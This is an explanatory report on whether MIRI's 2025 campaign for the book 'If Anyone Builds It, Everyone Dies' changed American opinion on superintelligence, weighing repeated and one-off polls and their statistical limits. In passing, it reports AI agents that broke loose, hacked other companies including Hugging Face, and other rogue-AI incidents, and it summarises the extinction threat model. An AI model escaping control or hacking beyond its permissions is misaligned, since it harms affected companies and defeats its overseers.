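# Did MIRI's 2025 campaign change public opinion on superintelligence? The evidence and its limits

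## What the campaign did and what would count as a shift in opinion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. On 16 September 2025 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers whose title states its argument. The book was the centre of a public campaign that began with the book's announcement in May 2025 and also included interviews and talks by Yudkowsky and Soares, an online supplement and a draft treaty.

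The campaign got plenty of attention. It is harder to tell whether it changed public opinion, because in the same months people were also hearing from other campaigners and the AI companies, and about a series of alarming incidents.

### Why a research institute took to warning the public

MIRI was a research group before it took up campaigning. In its end-of-year fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) said its main focus was technical research from 2000 to about 2022. In a 2023 *Written statement* to a US Senate forum, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2023), described it as a research nonprofit, founded in 2000, that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, though that description was already going out of date.

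In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI quoted Soares's verdict from December 2020 that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed". In a post on 1 April 2022, nominally a joke, Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem (how to make an AI reliably pursue what its makers intend), or even try very hard, as Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Someone who believes that, and who expects companies to build superintelligence anyway, has few options besides persuading the world to stop them.

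MIRI began trying to persuade the public well before the book came out. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), Yudkowsky opened a "new wave of public outreach" in early 2023 with an opinion piece in TIME and a TED talk. The TIME piece was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing. This makes the book's effect harder to measure, since an unknown number of people had encountered MIRI's argument two years before the book was published.

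In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said its objective was to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems) worldwide, and that nothing less would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares take the same view in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. They say this is not hyperbole, and that they hope to rally "enough key decision-makers and regular people" to prevent it.

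### The campaign, month by month

MIRI announced the book in May 2025 and shared a first batch of endorsements in June. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) appeared on 12 September, four days before the book came out. In that interview, Yudkowsky conceded that being blunt might put some people off, but said that "someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening."

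Little, Brown published the book in the United States on 16 September, and it came out in Britain two days later. The US launch is the natural line between "before" and "after", but it is imprecise because the campaign had already begun. MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* already lists a New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, an appearance by Soares on Steve Bannon's podcast *War Room*, and a long excerpt in The Atlantic. A poll taken in the second week of September would have included some people who had already seen part of the campaign.

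Afterwards the authors went on many podcasts, including Ezra Klein's and Sam Harris's, and the book became a bestseller. When the book launched, MIRI put *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on its website, next to the long online supplement. MIRI's governance team published a fuller text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November (MIRI 2026). It is 55 pages long, according to the newsletter *AI Radar #27*, so presumably few people read it.

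The campaign continued into 2026. In January Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress. By June, according to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), the book had editions in seven other languages, MIRI had published an opinion piece in The Hill calling for the US to lead a global halt, and a clip of Soares speaking at Harvard had gone viral on TikTok. In the same update MIRI promoted *The AI Doc*, a documentary that sold around 80,000 cinema tickets in its first ten days. MIRI did not make the film, though two of its staff appear in it, so it is unclear whether a viewer who left the cinema frightened of superintelligence should count towards MIRI's effect. Much of the other publicity in this period is similarly hard to attribute.

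### Five things that could change

"Public opinion" covers at least five different things, and somebody who says that the campaign shifted it could mean any of them.

| What could change | What it means | How a researcher might measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Having heard of superintelligence, or of the warning about it | "Have you heard or read anything about…?" |
| Belief | Thinking that superintelligence could cause human extinction | "How likely is it that…?" |
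| Support | Favouring a ban (a prohibition with no stated end) or a conditional pause (a halt until some condition is met, such as proof of safety) | "Would you support or oppose…?" |
| Salience | How much the issue matters to people compared with other issues, whichever side they take | "What is the most important problem facing the country?" |
| Action | Doing something about it | Counts of letters to representatives, donations, votes |

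In August 2025 a pollster describes superintelligence to a hypothetical voter, Dana, and asks whether the government should ban it. Dana has never heard the word, but she distrusts technology companies, so she says yes. In October she listens to Soares for an hour on a podcast. Now she knows the word and thinks there is a real chance of extinction. When the pollster asks the same question again, she still says yes. In the next election she votes on rent and health insurance, as she always has.

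Dana's awareness and belief changed, but her support for a ban did not, because she already fully supported one. The salience of the issue to her and her behaviour also stayed the same. If everyone in the country were like Dana, a poll on banning superintelligence would show no change, and a critic might conclude that the campaign had failed even though it had taught millions of people something. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. A large majority for a ban in October 2025 would not show that MIRI had persuaded anyone, since people like Dana supported a ban before they had heard of MIRI.

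MIRI's stated aims fall at both ends of the table. In its release-day post, MIRI named getting people talking as one of the primary goals, "not just policymakers and technical folks, but everyone", and it did not expect everyone to agree with every claim. That goal concerns awareness and salience, while the 2024 objective, a worldwide shutdown, concerns action by governments. Connecting the two requires assuming that enough talk among enough people leads to policy.

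The same distinctions apply to a dispute over a later MIRI advertisement. In November 2026, *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised a new MIRI video meant for cinemas. It said the video never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anybody, so viewers learn only that extinction is bad, which they already knew. Another forum member, Caleb Biddulph, replied that many people respond better to an emotional appeal first and arguments later. Both could be right, because an advertisement can make an issue feel pressing without changing people's reasons for believing in it.

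Donations are the only kind of action MIRI has counted in public, and they are a poor guide to public opinion across the country. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave to its December appeal, 195 of them for the first time. With matching funds, the appeal raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million, which was still MIRI's best result ever. Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million, nearly three times what the appeal had raised. His gift matters a great deal for what MIRI can do next, but it reflects only one person's opinion.

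### After the launch, or because of it

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people a question in August and finds 50% in favour of a ban, then asks a fresh 1,000 in November and finds 53%. Did opinion move? Possibly not. Each poll has a margin of error, the range around its figure that sampling chance alone would produce 95 times in 100. For a random sample of *n* people and a share *p*, the margin is about

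1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

which comes to 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 people and a share of one half. Chance affects both polls, however, so the margin on the difference between them is larger, about 4.4 points. A rise of three points is well within it. (The formula covers only the luck of the draw. If the pollster changed the wording in between, or drew people from a different panel, the error could be much larger and no formula would reveal it.)

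This makes the effect of a book very hard to measure. If the campaign reached 1% of American adults, roughly 2.7 million people, and turned every one of them from opposing a ban to supporting it, national support would rise by one point. That assumption is very generous, since no campaign persuades everyone it reaches. An ordinary national survey would still miss the change. To shrink the margin of error on the difference between two polls to one point, a pollster would need about 19,000 people in each. Unchanged poll results are therefore weak evidence that the campaign had no effect. A jump of ten points would probably be too big for the book's audience alone to explain.

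Suppose the rise is real, from 50% in August, before the launch, to 56% in November, measured with large samples and identical wording. That would show that opinion changed after the launch, but not that the campaign caused the change. The campaign's effect is the difference between support in November and the counterfactual, which is what support would have been that month without the campaign. If support would have risen to 55% anyway, the effect was one point, not six. If support stayed at 50% but would have fallen to 46% without the campaign, the effect was four points, even though the polls would show no change.

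Researchers can't observe what public opinion would have been without the campaign, so they have to estimate it, and every method has a weakness. They can extend the earlier trend, if there was a steady one. They can compare people who met the argument with people who did not, but people who buy a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were not a random sample of the population to begin with. They can randomly assign people to read the argument, which solves that problem, but this measures only the effect of reading it directly and misses the effect on people who hear it second-hand from journalists, colleagues and relatives.

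Before-and-after comparisons usually go wrong because of a confounder, another event that could have produced the same change at the same time. A public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence appeared in October 2025, weeks after the launch, and many more potential confounders followed over the next year. The anniversary post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists an Anthropic model with the hacking ability of a nation state and OpenAI agents that broke loose in May and were hacking other companies by July. Someone who grew afraid of AI in August 2026 may have been reacting to events like these without ever having heard of Yudkowsky.

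### MIRI's own account of its impact

MIRI published its fullest statement on the campaign's results in its fundraising appeal at the start of December 2025. It wrote that millions of people had viewed interviews and appearances by the two authors, and that ideas from the book, such as the phrase "grown, not crafted" for how engineers produce modern AI, were increasingly part of public discussion. It also said that mainstream coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentioned the possibility of rogue superintelligence. According to MIRI, its staff found the strangers and friends they talked to much more aware of the issue and more serious about it, and several members of Congress had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. MIRI cautioned, "It seems early to confidently assess the book's impact, but we see promising signs."

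An outsider can count views and press mentions, although one person can account for several views and a mention doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The claim about strangers and friends is much weaker. People who know someone at MIRI are unusual, people who talk to a MIRI employee about AI tend to be polite, and nobody recorded what such people thought a year earlier. Others had the opposite impression. In the blurb for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a 2026 podcast episode that features Soares's book, the producers wrote that after the alarm of a few years ago people had collectively "stopped talking about the end of the world". They offered no count either, so neither impression is much better supported than the other.

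A reader of the appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum asked which MIRI projects had been successes and how MIRI could tell. A MIRI employee, speaking only personally, answered that the book "feels like a slam dunk" but gave no measure. The employee explained that MIRI wants the freedom to try many odd things that each have a small chance of working, and fears that an organisation which must justify every step will only attempt what is easy to justify. That is a reasonable way to run a small nonprofit, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a project succeeded.

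MIRI did see the gap. In the appeal, it said it needed someone to measure how effective different communications and arguments were, and in a hiring notice later that month MIRI (2025) advertised for an analyst to track "what is actually working". But an analyst who starts in 2026 starts too late to survey people's views in August 2025. This work is also narrower than measuring public opinion, since message testing can show which metaphor makes an argument easier to understand without showing whether the country has changed its mind.

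MIRI's statements from 2026 do not fill the gap. Neither of its June updates gives a figure for the public at large. The closest they come is mentioning a survey of the audience before and after Soares's Harvard talk. In September, Soares wrote in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that a weaker form of his view, at least a 10% chance of extinction if companies rush to build superintelligence, "has gone mainstream among AI researchers". That claim is about researchers, many of whom had been following the debate for years, rather than the public. By early November, MIRI was announcing on its website that "the global conversation on AI has begun". It attributed this to an Anthropic researcher's resignation, calls for a slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees, and a series of incidents with rogue AI.

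## One-off polls on banning or pausing superintelligence

Pollsters asked Americans about stopping superintelligence two years before the launch. From 2 to 6 September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants tighter AI regulation. Vox reported that 63% said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence.

This was a one-off poll, meaning that no pollster is known to have asked the question in the same words at another date. Nearly all the later polls about bans and pauses are one-offs too. A one-off poll can show how many people chose an answer that week, but not whether that number was rising or falling. Comparing several of them doesn't reliably show a trend either, because their wording differs.

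### Support before the book

Vox took the 2023 question to be about preventing superintelligence. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* gives the same figure but quotes one of the questions as being about whether regulation should have "the goal of delaying" it. Someone who wants ten more years of safety research could support delay but oppose prevention. The margin of error was 3.2 points, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll shows voters oppose open sourcing AI models* (2023).

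In the same survey, AIPI tested the usual argument for racing ahead, that China will otherwise get there first. Five questions each put the argument differently, and a majority rejected it every time. In one of them, 67% wanted to restrict how powerful AI models can become even if American companies risked falling behind China, and 14% disagreed. So these voters favoured restriction even when they were given a reason to oppose it.

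Other results from 2023 point the same way, though some differ widely. In a YouGov and AIPI poll that summer, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that when AIPI used a more detailed version of the question, 72% again wanted to slow down, but 15% wanted to speed up. In the 2023 AIMS survey itself, only 49% thought development was too fast, while 30% thought the pace was fine and 19% weren't sure.

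The gap is widest for pauses. AI Impacts, a research group that collected the early polls, lists an AIPI/YouGov question on "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research", which 49% supported and 25% opposed. It also lists a YouGov question on a six-month pause, which 80% supported (58% strongly and 22% somewhat) and 19% opposed. Opposition was similar in the two polls, but about a quarter of respondents took neither side in the first and almost nobody did in the second. Much of the extra support for the six-month pause probably came from people with no firm view.

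In May 2025, the month MIRI announced the book, 77% of respondents to the Axios Harris 100 poll said companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, while 23% preferred speed despite errors (The Daily Beast, *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 2025). Because the question paired speed with errors, which few people would defend, the 77% is weak evidence about a pause. It does show that caution was easy to agree with before the launch.

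### Polls taken after the launch

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published a poll of 2,000 adults on 19 October 2025. The interviews took place between 29 September and 5 October, according to FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). They began thirteen days after the book's launch, so the poll can't serve as a baseline.

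In that poll, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. On a separate question, 64% also said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, puts the "never" group at 30%, which leaves about 34% who would wait for proof. A larger share, 73%, supported "slow, heavily regulated" development.

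Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll that asked likely voters (people whom the pollster expects to vote) about a list of principles. On prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and strong public support, 69% agreed, 9% disagreed and 24% were unsure. Fewer people, 13% to 18%, were unsure about four neighbouring statements on human control.

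AIPI returned to the subject in June 2026. This time, its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) emphasised that most voters preferred safety rules to an outright ban. Three polls followed within three weeks in September. In the first, by the progressive polling firm Data for Progress, 68% of likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, Common Dreams reported. A week later, YouGov interviewed adults for CBS News, whose *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that they wanted to slow AI down but that very few wanted to stop it completely.

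In a Quinnipiac University poll that offered four options, 30% of respondents wanted to pause powerful AI until its safety could be assessed, while 47% wanted only to slow it down for the same purpose, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* gives the sample and dates.

In the table, quotation marks enclose the pollster's own words and the other questions are paraphrases.

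| Field dates | Sponsor and pollster | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | YouGov | — | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 80% support, 19% oppose |
| 2023 | AIPI / YouGov | — | "A legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | 49% support, 25% oppose |
| 2–6 Sept 2023 | AIPI / YouGov | 1,118 voters | Should regulation actively prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes |
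| *16 Sept 2025* | *The launch* | | | |
| 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025 | FLI / Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults | "Immediate pause" on advanced AI until proven safe | 64% support |
| Same poll | FLI / Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults | "Slow, heavily regulated" development | 73% support |
| Same poll | FLI / Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% never or not until proven safe (30% never) |
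| 19–20 Feb 2026 | FLI | 1,004 likely voters | "Development of superintelligence should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus…" | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
| 10–11 June 2026 | AIPI | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Same poll | AIPI | 1,007 likely voters | The same ban, or regulatory guardrails? | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
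| Same poll | AIPI | 1,007 likely voters | Companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" until they show control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Published 9 Sept 2026 | Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely voters | Bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| 16–18 Sept 2026 | CBS News / YouGov | 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development? | Slow down; very few for a complete stop |
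| 24–27 Sept 2026 | Quinnipiac | 1,202 adults | Pause, slow, continue or speed up powerful AI? | 30% pause, 47% slow, 14% continue, 5% speed up |

Read down the last column, support for stopping runs from "very few" to 82%, all within a few months of 2026.

### How the same ban got 63% and 21%

AIPI's June survey explains much of the spread, because it kept the ban the same and changed the alternative. The "Ban" option would make it illegal to build AI systems more powerful than today's until research had proved such systems safe (full wording in AI Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026). When the alternative was no regulation, voters chose the ban by 63% to 17%. When it was "regulatory guardrails", meaning mandatory safety and security measures for the most advanced models, the ban lost by 66% to 21%.

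The descriptions of the ban differ by only a couple of words, and both results come from the same two days of polling. Support was 42 points lower in one result because voters had an alternative they preferred.

All of them could have been consistent. A voter who likes guardrails best, a ban second and no regulation least would pick the ban in the first pairing and reject it in the second. In AIPI's third pairing, guardrails beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, which fits that ranking. A ban seems to be a second choice for many voters, so support for it depends on whether guardrails are also an option.

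AIPI ran a similar test on local data centres, this time with identical wording for the ban. Support for a ban was 57% when the only alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative included rules on safety, security and worker retraining. This 19-point drop is less than half the drop in the earlier test, perhaps because people dislike data centres for reasons that AI safety rules don't address.

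The 82% in the table is harder to reconcile with the 21%. Those 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control, which is a conditional pause, and AIPI's "ban" was also a conditional pause. The toplines suggest that everybody answered both questions. If so, at least 48% of the sample (82 + 66 − 100) agreed that companies should wait and also preferred guardrails to a ban. Perhaps these voters thought the guardrails would make companies wait. Or perhaps they agreed with the statement because it sounded reasonable, and thought harder when they had to choose between policies.

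A supporter of MIRI could object to the guardrails option. AIPI described the guardrails as addressing extreme risks, including by preventing AI from evading human control, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows how to do that for a superintelligence. On this view, it is no surprise that most voters chose guardrails over stopping, since the guardrails as described made stopping unnecessary. The objection is reasonable, but it applies just as well to the ban's victory over "no regulation", which few politicians would defend in those terms. AIPI interprets that victory as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition".

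AIPI also measured support for federal oversight of advanced AI in eight framings and got between 59% and 78%. It presents this as a sign that support is solid, and a majority did favour oversight every time. But a 19-point spread between questions on one broad subject in one survey makes it risky to infer a change in opinion from polls with different wording, since the campaign's whole effect could easily be smaller than that.

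### Other reasons the figures differ

Quinnipiac offered slowing down as an option, and 47% of respondents chose it. If the only options had been a pause and the present pace, many of them would probably have chosen the pause, and the headline result would have been a large majority for stopping. FLI's respondents rated each approach separately, so they could support more than one. At least 37% of them (64 + 73 − 100) must have supported both an immediate pause and slow development, even though a pause would stop development. Among the respondents who knew least about AI, the immediate pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39% of that group also supported unrestricted development.

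The Data for Progress result has the opposite problem, because its question combined two policies. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. The pause would end once a new federal regulator had set rules. Voters who wanted only the pause or only the ban could not say so. FLI's 2025 question separates the two positions better, and 30% chose "never". This is less than half the bill's support, which suggests that many of the bill's supporters would be content with something less than a permanent ban.

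Poll answers can also depend on what respondents read first. Bryson Gillette described superhuman AI to its respondents and said it might follow within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts. They then judged lists of possible benefits and risks, with human extinction among the risks. This is a fair way to find out what people think after hearing both sides, but a poor way to find out whether a book has spread one of those sides, because even respondents who had never heard of the book had read a short version of its argument before they reached the policy questions.

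By contrast, the voters polled in February 2026 chose one paragraph from each of six pairs before they reached the statement on superintelligence. Most of the pairs set human control or accountability against speed and light regulation.

The polls also did not all cover the same technology. Bryson Gillette defined superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to what MIRI means by superintelligence. The bill covers programs that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. CBS News reported views on AI in general. AIPI's ban would have stopped anything more powerful than the models of June 2026, including a slightly better version of an ordinary chatbot. The 21% who chose it therefore do not measure support for a ban on superintelligence alone, which might well be higher.

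Whether a poll samples adults or likely voters matters less, and even the direction of the effect is unclear. Likely voters tend to be older, and in AIPI's survey 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, against 41% of those under 35. But in an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, people under 30 were more worried about the pace of AI than people over 60, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Even with AIPI's 32-point gap, raising the oldest group's share of the sample by ten percentage points and lowering the youngest group's by ten would change the overall figure by about three points.

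AIPI recruited 1,007 voters in June 2026 from online panels that people choose to join, and weighted their answers to match the electorate. Weighting made the results less precise, so AIPI's stated margin of error is 4.2 points, which is what the usual formula gives for a random sample of about 544 people. In 2023 AIPI had YouGov repeat some of its questions word for word, and the results were close. This is some reassurance about the panels, but it doesn't remove the effect of the wording, which was the same in both polls.

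AIPI, one of the sponsors, wrote in 2023 that its core mission was "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns about the future of AI", which gives it a motive to ask questions that elicit concern. AI Impacts cautions readers about AIPI for this reason and adds that Data for Progress may have an agenda too. But the highest support for a pause in 2023, 80%, is listed under YouGov's name alone, and the 21% for a ban comes from AIPI. Sponsorship probably affects the answers less than it affects which questions pollsters ask and which results they headline. A campaigner for a ban could have used AIPI's June toplines to write a very different report, leading with the 63% and the 82%.

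### 63% in 2023 and 64% in 2025

In September 2023, 63% wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence. In autumn 2025, just after the launch, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI. These are different policies, so the similar percentages don't show that opinion stayed the same, though a hurried reader might compare them and conclude that two years of warnings and a bestselling book had changed nothing.

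Sampling error alone weakens that conclusion. The margins of the two polls, 3.2 and 2.2 points, combine to a margin of about 3.9 on the difference, so even with identical questions the true change could have been anything from a fall of three points to a rise of five. But the questions were not identical, and the difference between the two figures is really a sum:

observed difference = real change + effect of wording + effect of who answered + chance

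The observed difference is one point. Ignoring chance and the difference between voters and adults, if FLI's question was ten points easier to agree with than AIPI's, real support fell by nine points. If it was ten points harder, real support rose by eleven. Ten points is a modest guess, given that AIPI moved support for a ban by 42 points just by changing the alternative. The two figures are compatible with a large rise, a large fall or no change, so they help neither the campaign's critics nor its supporters.

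The apparent trend depends on which poll is used as the baseline. Support appears to have risen 15 points by autumn 2025 if the baseline is the 49% who backed a legally enforced pause in 2023, but to have fallen 16 points if it is the 80% who backed a six-month pause in YouGov's poll. AIPI's polls alone would show a fall from 63% for preventing superintelligence in 2023 to 21% for a ban in 2026. Five figures that each measure something different would together show almost no change: AIPI's 63% from 2023, FLI's two results of 64%, the 63% who preferred a ban to no regulation, and the 64% of adults who said in the Associated Press poll of October 2026 that AI was developing too fast.

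FLI does not seem to have been trying to repeat AIPI's question. It said that, to its knowledge, its survey was the first large public one specifically about American attitudes to such systems.

*Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, lists some two dozen polls and concludes that the public has been consistent for a decade and has lately turned more sharply against AI, though the oldest poll listed is from December 2021. Most of the polls cover different topics, from deepfakes to AI-controlled weapons, and few come with an earlier result for comparison. One entry says that 80% of voters in a Fox News poll said "go slow". According to Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten chose a "careful approach" over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The two phrases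 are similar in meaning, but a list that rewords answers this way will look more consistent than the answers were.

### The majority that was already there

YouGov found majority support for restricting AI in September 2023, two years before the book, so the book cannot have created that majority. Even at the bottom of the poll's margin of error, support was just under 60%. However, the poll does not show what people thought before MIRI began its public outreach, because Yudkowsky's TIME article had appeared earlier that year.

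The early majority also limits how much the campaign could have increased support for restriction. If six or seven in ten voters already supported it, fewer were left to persuade, and some of those had firm reasons to oppose it. More of the campaign's effect would have to appear as stronger agreement among existing supporters. In February 2026, 45% of voters strongly agreed and 24% somewhat agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus. No pollster seems to have asked voters about that statement before the launch, so we can't tell whether strong agreement rose or fell.

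None of the polls in the table covers the international halt that MIRI is asking for. AIPI came closest in June 2026 with a question about a much milder proposal, that the United States work with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI. 55% of respondents supported this and 26% opposed it.

A full stop was also a minority choice in 2026 when polls offered less drastic options. About a year after the launch, only 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose even a temporary pause, and very few people in the CBS News poll wanted to end AI development altogether. The earlier polls on bans and pauses can't show whether that minority has grown or shrunk since the summer of 2025, because none of them offered the same choices.

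## Questions asked in the same words before and after the launch

When a pollster asks comparable samples the same question at two dates, the wording can't explain a difference between the results. Recruiting people the same way both times keeps differences between the samples small, and readers can estimate how much of the change might be due to chance. Repeated questions are therefore the best polling evidence on whether opinion changed.

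Our World in Data, a site that publishes long-run statistics, notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare and that most surveys capture a single moment. Four survey series span the September 2025 launch. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats questions from April 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers the latest wave of its survey with Bentley University, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) continues a yearly series that began in 2021. YouGov's *AI* (2026) repeats several questions from 2025, including the only repeated question about human extinction. None of the four covers a ban on superintelligence.

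### How large a change has to be

If two polls have margins of error *m*₁ and *m*₂, the margin on the change between them is

√( *m*₁² + *m*₂² )

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,122 adult citizens from 8 to 11 August 2025 and has a margin of error of 3.9 points. A purely random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.9 points. The survey's margin is larger because YouGov weighted the responses, counting some respondents as more than six people and others as about a twentieth of one. The usual approximation multiplies the random-sample margin by √(1 + *s*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of the weights. Here *s* was 0.891, so the multiplier is 1.34, which raises the margin from 2.9 to 3.9 points.

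Two polls with this one's 3.9-point margin of error must differ by about 5.5 points (3.9 × √2) before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Even if opinion really changed by 5.5 points, the measured change would fall below that threshold about half the time because of sampling error. Opinion would have to move by nearly eight points, or about 21 million American adults, for the polls to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

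The table applies this test to the main repeated questions. The margins are for answers near 50% and shrink a little for answers further from it.

| Series and answer | Before the launch | After the launch | Change | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | +11 | about 4.7 |
| Same: more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% | +10 | about 4.7 |
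| Same: AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% | 70% | +14 | about 4.7 |
| Same: government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% | +5 | about 4.7 |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | +8 | — |
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) | +2 | at least 2.3 |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% (June 2025) | 45% (March–April 2026) | +2 | 5.5 |
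| Same: AI's effects on society will be negative | 45% (August 2025) | 46% (March–April 2026) | +1 | 5.4 |
| Same: AI's effects on my own life will be negative | 31% (August 2025) | 28% (March–April 2026) | −3 | 5.4 |

Some of the margins of error for these changes rest on assumptions. Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll had a margin of 3.3 points, and the 4.7-point margin for the change assumes that the April 2025 poll was about as precise. Pew's figure assumes two purely random samples as large as its 2026 one, 3,488 adults, so the true margin is somewhat wider. For Gallup, a change of eight points is statistically significant as long as each wave had a margin under 5.7 points. Even a random sample of 300 people would achieve that, and national surveys are nearly always larger.

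By this test, the rises in the Quinnipiac and Gallup series are real, while chance could account for every change in the Pew and YouGov rows. The five-point rise on regulation is doubtful, because pollsters round to whole numbers, which can add or remove almost a point. By design, the test also gives a false alarm about once in 20 comparisons, and Quinnipiac repeated more than a dozen questions.

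### Daily harm, schools and jobs

The largest changes are all in one pollster's results. Quinnipiac telephoned 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March 2026 and asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm had risen 11 points since April 2025. In net terms, about seven of those points came from people with no opinion, whose share fell from 18% to 11%, and four from people expecting more good, whose share fell from 38% to 34%.

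The trend tables in the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) show that opinion of AI worsened on some questions and barely changed on others. The share who thought the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%. Among people with jobs, the share worried that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%; it had been 24% in May 2023. Trust in the information AI provides barely changed, as did the public's already very low opinion of how open businesses are about using AI.

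These subjects are far from MIRI's, and a reader could accept everything in the book without thinking that chatbots are bad for schools. The book could still have affected the answers, because someone who has come to fear extinction might well answer "more harm than good" to any question about AI. But if many people had done this, concern about extinction should have risen at least as much as concern about homework.

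Quinnipiac asked the daily-life question a third time in late September 2026. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents in its introduction. Yet 53% expected more harm than good, down two points from March. Perhaps people don't think of rogue agents when asked about their day-to-day lives. If so, the question would also fail to measure much of any effect MIRI's campaign had.

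### Concern about the end of the human race

Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of the questions asked both before and after the launch, this one is closest to the book's thesis. The percentages below combine "very" and "somewhat" concerned, and the last column shows a second YouGov question for comparison.

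| Date of survey | Concerned that AI will end the human race | AI's effects on society will be negative |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (20,810 adults) | 46% | — |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | — |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
| April 2025 | — | 41% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | 47% |
| 8–11 August 2025 | — | 45% |
| *16 September 2025: the launch* | | |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% | 46% |

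YouGov published the first figure, and the second is from its *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). MarketingProfs, a marketing site, reported the 36% for late 2024. The March and June 2025 readings and the society series from December 2024 to June 2025 are from YouGov (2025).

Concern about extinction rose by six points between March and June 2025, just enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. It rose by another two points between June 2025 and the following spring. The margin of error on that second change is 5.5 points, so the real change could have been anything from a fall of about three points to a rise of about seven. The polls can't rule out a seven-point rise, which would be a great success for any campaign, but they make a rise of ten points or more unlikely.

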